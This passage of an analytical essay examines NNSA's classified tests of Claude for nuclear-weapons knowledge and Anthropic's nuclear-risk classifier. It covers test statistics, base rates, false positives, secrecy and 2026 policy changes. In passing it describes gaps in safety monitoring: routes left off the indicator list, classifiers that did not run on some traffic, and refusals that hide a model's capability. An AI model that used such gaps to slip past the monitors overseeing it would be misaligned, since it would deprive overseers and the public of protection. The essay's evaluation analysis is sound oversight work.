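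If the questions are poor and reveal the capability only 30% of the time, the tests miss 70 dangerous models. Then 70 of the 970 models that pass are dangerous, or about 7%, which is only slightly lower than the original 10%.

| Chance of a dangerous capability before testing | Chance after good questions (90%) find nothing | Chance after poor questions (30%) find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 7% |
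| 50% | 9% | 41% |

The numbers also support Khlaaf's point that finding nothing does not show that the questions were good. With a 10% starting chance, a test with good questions finds nothing 91% of the time, and a test with poor ones finds nothing 97% of the time. Someone who began with a 50% belief that the questions were good would lower it only to 48% after the test found nothing.

The quality of the questions also matters more as models improve. If 10% was a fair starting estimate of the chance that a 2024 Claude model was dangerous, the estimate should probably be higher for a model that can do research-level physics. With a starting estimate of 50%, a model that passes still has a 9% chance of being dangerous if the questions are good, and a 41% chance if they are poor.

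Her argument has two limits. She hypothesizes that the tests found nothing, but NNSA has not published the results. If Claude's answers alarmed the testers, at least some of the questions worked. The calculation also applies only to the tests of the model, not to the risk indicators, which draw on NNSA's own expertise as well.

NNSA could test how well its questions work by trying them on a model known to contain sensitive information, much as medical laboratories check a disease test on a sample known to be positive. One team would train a model on, say, 40 pieces of sensitive information, and testers who did not know what these were would question it just as they had questioned Claude. If the testers recovered 36 of them, the questions would elicit about 90% of the sensitive information in a model.

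Training a model on real secrets would create what Khlaaf fears, and the model might count as Restricted Data, in which case NNSA would have to keep it on a classified system. Training it on invented facts would be safer but less realistic.

Planting facts in a model would also test only how well the testers can extract information it already contains. To find out whether testers would notice a model assembling knowledge from public sources, NNSA would need a model known to be able to solve a comparable problem unaided, and testers who did not know which problem it was. It would also need a reliable answer key. The physicists who supplied problems to Chandra and colleagues got some of their own solutions wrong, and if NNSA's key had the same kind of mistake, a tester would record a correct, dangerous answer as a harmless failure.

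## What outsiders can verify about the classified tests and the classifier

NNSA may have checked its questions in a similar way, but outsiders cannot tell. The main public account of the testing is one paragraph in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In it, Anthropic says that it sees only a summary of NNSA's results and publishes none of them.

The same document has more than ten pages on biological weapons. In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring such a weapon. Participants with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would add significant risk. It decided that 2.5 was close enough that it could not rule out the need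 for stronger protections.

A reader can object that the groups were small or that 2.8 is too generous, but Anthropic gives no score or threshold for nuclear weapons that a reader could assess. It also doesn't say whether NNSA tested a version of Claude without safeguards. If NNSA tested only the ordinary model, which is trained to refuse harmful requests, a refusal wouldn't show whether the model could answer.

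### Who has to trust whom

The public has to trust NNSA's judgment, and to some extent so does Anthropic. Neither partner appears to see all of the evidence:

| | NNSA | Anthropic | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA's questions and Claude's answers | Yes | High-level metrics and guidance | No |
| Risk indicators | Yes | Yes | No |
| Results on synthetic prompts | Yes | Yes | Three percentages |
| Real conversations that the classifier flagged | Apparently not | Yes | Two examples |

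Of the two partners, only NNSA can judge whether the list of risk indicators leaves out something important, and apparently only Anthropic can see how the classifier treats real users.

Stephenson told WIRED that he was uneasy about how much trust this places in the people who decide what the classifier covers. If NNSA left one route to a weapon off its list, the omission could easily go unnoticed. Anthropic generated the synthetic prompts from NNSA's examples, so the prompts would probably leave out that route too, and the classifier's score would not drop. NNSA could also have drawn the indicators too broadly, in which case arms control researchers might have their conversations flagged without ever learning of it.

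There are good reasons for much of the secrecy. If NNSA published Claude's graded answers, anyone trying to build a weapon could use them to confirm parts of a design and avoid mistakes. Publishing the risk indicators would show users which words and topics to avoid. Even an overall score could help a proliferator decide which model to use. If NNSA published only reassuring results, people would suspect a worrying one the first time it published nothing, which is an argument for never publishing any results.

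These reasons apply less to facts about the method. A weapons builder would probably gain little from knowing how many hours NNSA spent on the tests, which versions of Claude it used, or whether those versions had safeguards. These facts would help outsiders judge how seriously to take the result, though they would not prove that the questions were good.

### What the test figures show

The public has more information about the classifier than about the classified tests. Anthropic reported a detection rate of 94.8%, no false positives and an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Since there were no false positives, every error was a concerning prompt that the classifier missed. Those errors made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the concerning ones, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) must have been concerning.

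FedScoop reported more than 300 prompts. If there were 300, about 220 were concerning and 80 benign, and the classifier missed about 11 of the concerning ones.

The accuracy figure depends heavily on this mix. A classifier that labeled every prompt as concerning would have scored 73% on the same test. In real traffic, where concerning conversations are presumably very rare, a classifier that never flagged anything could be more than 99.9% accurate while missing every concerning conversation.

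Eighty benign prompts are also too few to show that false positives are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of benign conversations would have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 80 of them (0.963 to the power of 80 is about 0.05). By the usual statistical standard, the test can't exclude a false positive rate of up to about 3.7%. The detection rate is more reliable because the test used a larger number of concerning prompts, but sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 91% to 97%.

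Both calculations assume that the prompts were independent of each other and resembled real conversations, which is doubtful. Many of the prompts were probably variations on NNSA's examples, and Anthropic acknowledged that the synthetic data "provided clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges," while real traffic was "more complex and surprising." If Axios was right that the prompts were used for training as well as testing, the classifier would probably perform worse on new conversations than it did in the test.

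The false positive rate matters because so few users are likely to be seeking help with a nuclear weapon. If 100 of a million conversations are concerning, a classifier with a 94.8% detection rate flags about 95 of them. If it also flags 1% of the rest, that adds about 10,000 benign conversations, and fewer than 1 in 100 flagged conversations is concerning. The table shows how this share changes with the false positive rate.

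| False positive rate | Benign conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | About 37,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 49% |

Anthropic's test cannot distinguish between these rows. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would have to run about 3,000 benign prompts without an error.

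The example probably overstates the number of false flags. Most conversations with Claude have nothing to do with nuclear matters, and the classifier would be unlikely to confuse them with weapons work. The benign test prompts were presumably about subjects such as nuclear energy and medicine. Suppose that only 10,000 of the million conversations touch on nuclear matters, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones among those and none of the rest. It would then produce about 100 false flags and 95 correct ones, so about half of its flags would be right. Anthropic presumably has the counts needed to tell which estimate is closer to the truth, but its post does not include them.

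False flags also do less harm because the classifier monitors conversations instead of blocking them. If it wrongly flagged 10,000 legitimate conversations, reviewers would waste time and users would lose some privacy, whereas a blocking tool would cut off all 10,000.

### Evidence from real conversations

Anthropic wrote that the classifier "still performed well" on real traffic, but it supported this with two examples and gave no counts. In one example, the classifier wrongly flagged content about Middle East news, and a second tool corrected the errors.

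This suggests that the false positive rate can rise when nuclear weapons are in the news and many people have an innocent reason to ask about them. The episode also shows that the second tool can reduce false flags. But because that tool processes only flagged conversations, it can't catch a concerning one that the classifier missed. It might also dismiss a conversation that deserved attention, and Anthropic did not publish an error rate for it.

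The other episode, in which the classifier flagged prompts from Anthropic's unsuspecting red-teamers, is better evidence of detection than the synthetic test. But Anthropic did not report how many prompts there were, and catching all of 3 would be much weaker evidence than catching all of 300.

Outsiders also can't check whether a safeguard is running on the traffic it is supposed to cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in its August 2026 Risk Report. But that report covers only certain categories of risk, and nuclear weapons are not one of them, so a similar gap in the nuclear classifier might never become public.

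On this evidence, "security theater" is too harsh a label for the classifier. It caught the red-teamers' prompts, which a purely symbolic tool would not have done, and it was built with NNSA's list, which reflects expertise that Anthropic could not have supplied. The label fits the publicity somewhat better, because a test on about 300 synthetic prompts does not justify the confidence that readers may take from "96% accuracy", especially when the classifier scans an undisclosed share of traffic and does not block anything.

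### The 2026 dispute with the government

All of this depends on cooperation between Anthropic and the government, which President Trump put in doubt on February 27, 2026, when he ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, he gave them six months to phase it out. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reports that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 5.

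The dispute could damage research on nuclear risk. NNSA has to use Claude to test it, so an order to stop using the technology would, if taken literally, also stop the tests. Anthropic has no nuclear tests of its own, and it has since released models much more capable than those NNSA tested in 2024. The classifier could continue for a while, because Anthropic runs it and already has the list of risk indicators. But without NNSA, nobody with access to the relevant secrets would be updating the list or checking the results.

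On the other hand, the government could reasonably distinguish between relying on a product and testing it for danger. If it considers a company a security risk, it has more reason to find out what that company's models can do. DOE's March statement about reviewing its Anthropic contracts did not address this distinction.

Relations improved for a time. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House led a thaw after the Pentagon dispute, but that relations had soured again by June. Later that month, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to one of Anthropic's models. (That is the electronic intelligence agency, which is separate from NNSA.)

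The six-month phase-out would have ended in late August, and it remains unclear whether NNSA still tests Claude. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the partnership as continuing, but Anthropic published it in February, before the order, so it doesn't show whether the partnership survived.

### Nuclear risk in Anthropic's 2026 policies

Three days before the president's order, Anthropic gave nuclear weapons a smaller place in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The weapons thresholds in earlier versions covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. According to Anthropic (2026), the company added the higher of the two thresholds, on help for state programs, as recently as March 2025.

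Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, keeps almost the same wording for the lower threshold, which covers help for people with a basic technical background. But both the lower and higher thresholds now apply only to "chemical and/or biological" weapons, leaving out radiological and nuclear ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, leaves them out too.

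Nuclear weapons could still fall under a different threshold, for AI that automates or dramatically accelerates research in fields that affect international security. Anthropic lists weapons development as one of those fields, along with energy, robotics and AI, but for now it evaluates only AI research under this threshold, partly because that is easier to assess.

Anthropic may still consider nuclear weapons a danger even though it dropped them from the thresholds. The company says the policy focuses on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and its usage policy deals with other concerns. One plausible reason for the change is that a would-be nuclear power needs fissile material, which a chatbot can't provide, though this was also true in 2025, when nuclear weapons were still on the list.

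Anthropic's other documents from 2026 follow the same pattern. According to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report covers risks from autonomy, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. A framework on Anthropic's website that sets out obligations for AI developers prioritizes biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 lists chemical and biological tests but has no nuclear section. NNSA might still be testing the models privately, but readers couldn't tell from these documents.

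This also limits what independent reviewers can do. Under version 3.4 of the policy, outside experts who review a Risk Report see all of it except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They then comment publicly on the report's reasoning and on whether the redactions in the public version were justified. Their reviews could give the public an informed second opinion on biological weapons, but not on the nuclear tests. The Risk Reports do not cover nuclear weapons, Anthropic could not legally show Restricted Data to reviewers without the right clearances, and it does not have NNSA's detailed findings.

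Outside review is not routine, even for the risks that the reports do cover. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request an outside review, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August report.

### Use by other companies

Anthropic hoped that other AI developers would copy the classifier, but its August 2025 post does not name any company that had agreed to do so. The software may be easy to implement, as a spokesperson told FedScoop, but a company that wanted the same expert checks would also need NNSA's time and cooperation.

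The classifier would be more valuable if other companies used it too, because someone who fears being caught by Anthropic can try another company's chatbot. Even then, it would miss some conversations, because many capable models are free to download and a developer can't monitor conversations on a user's own computer.

A second company could also provide some of the missing independent evidence by building its own classifier from NNSA's list and testing it on prompts that Anthropic had not written. The results would show whether Anthropic's figures were typical, but not whether the list was complete, since both companies would be using the same list.
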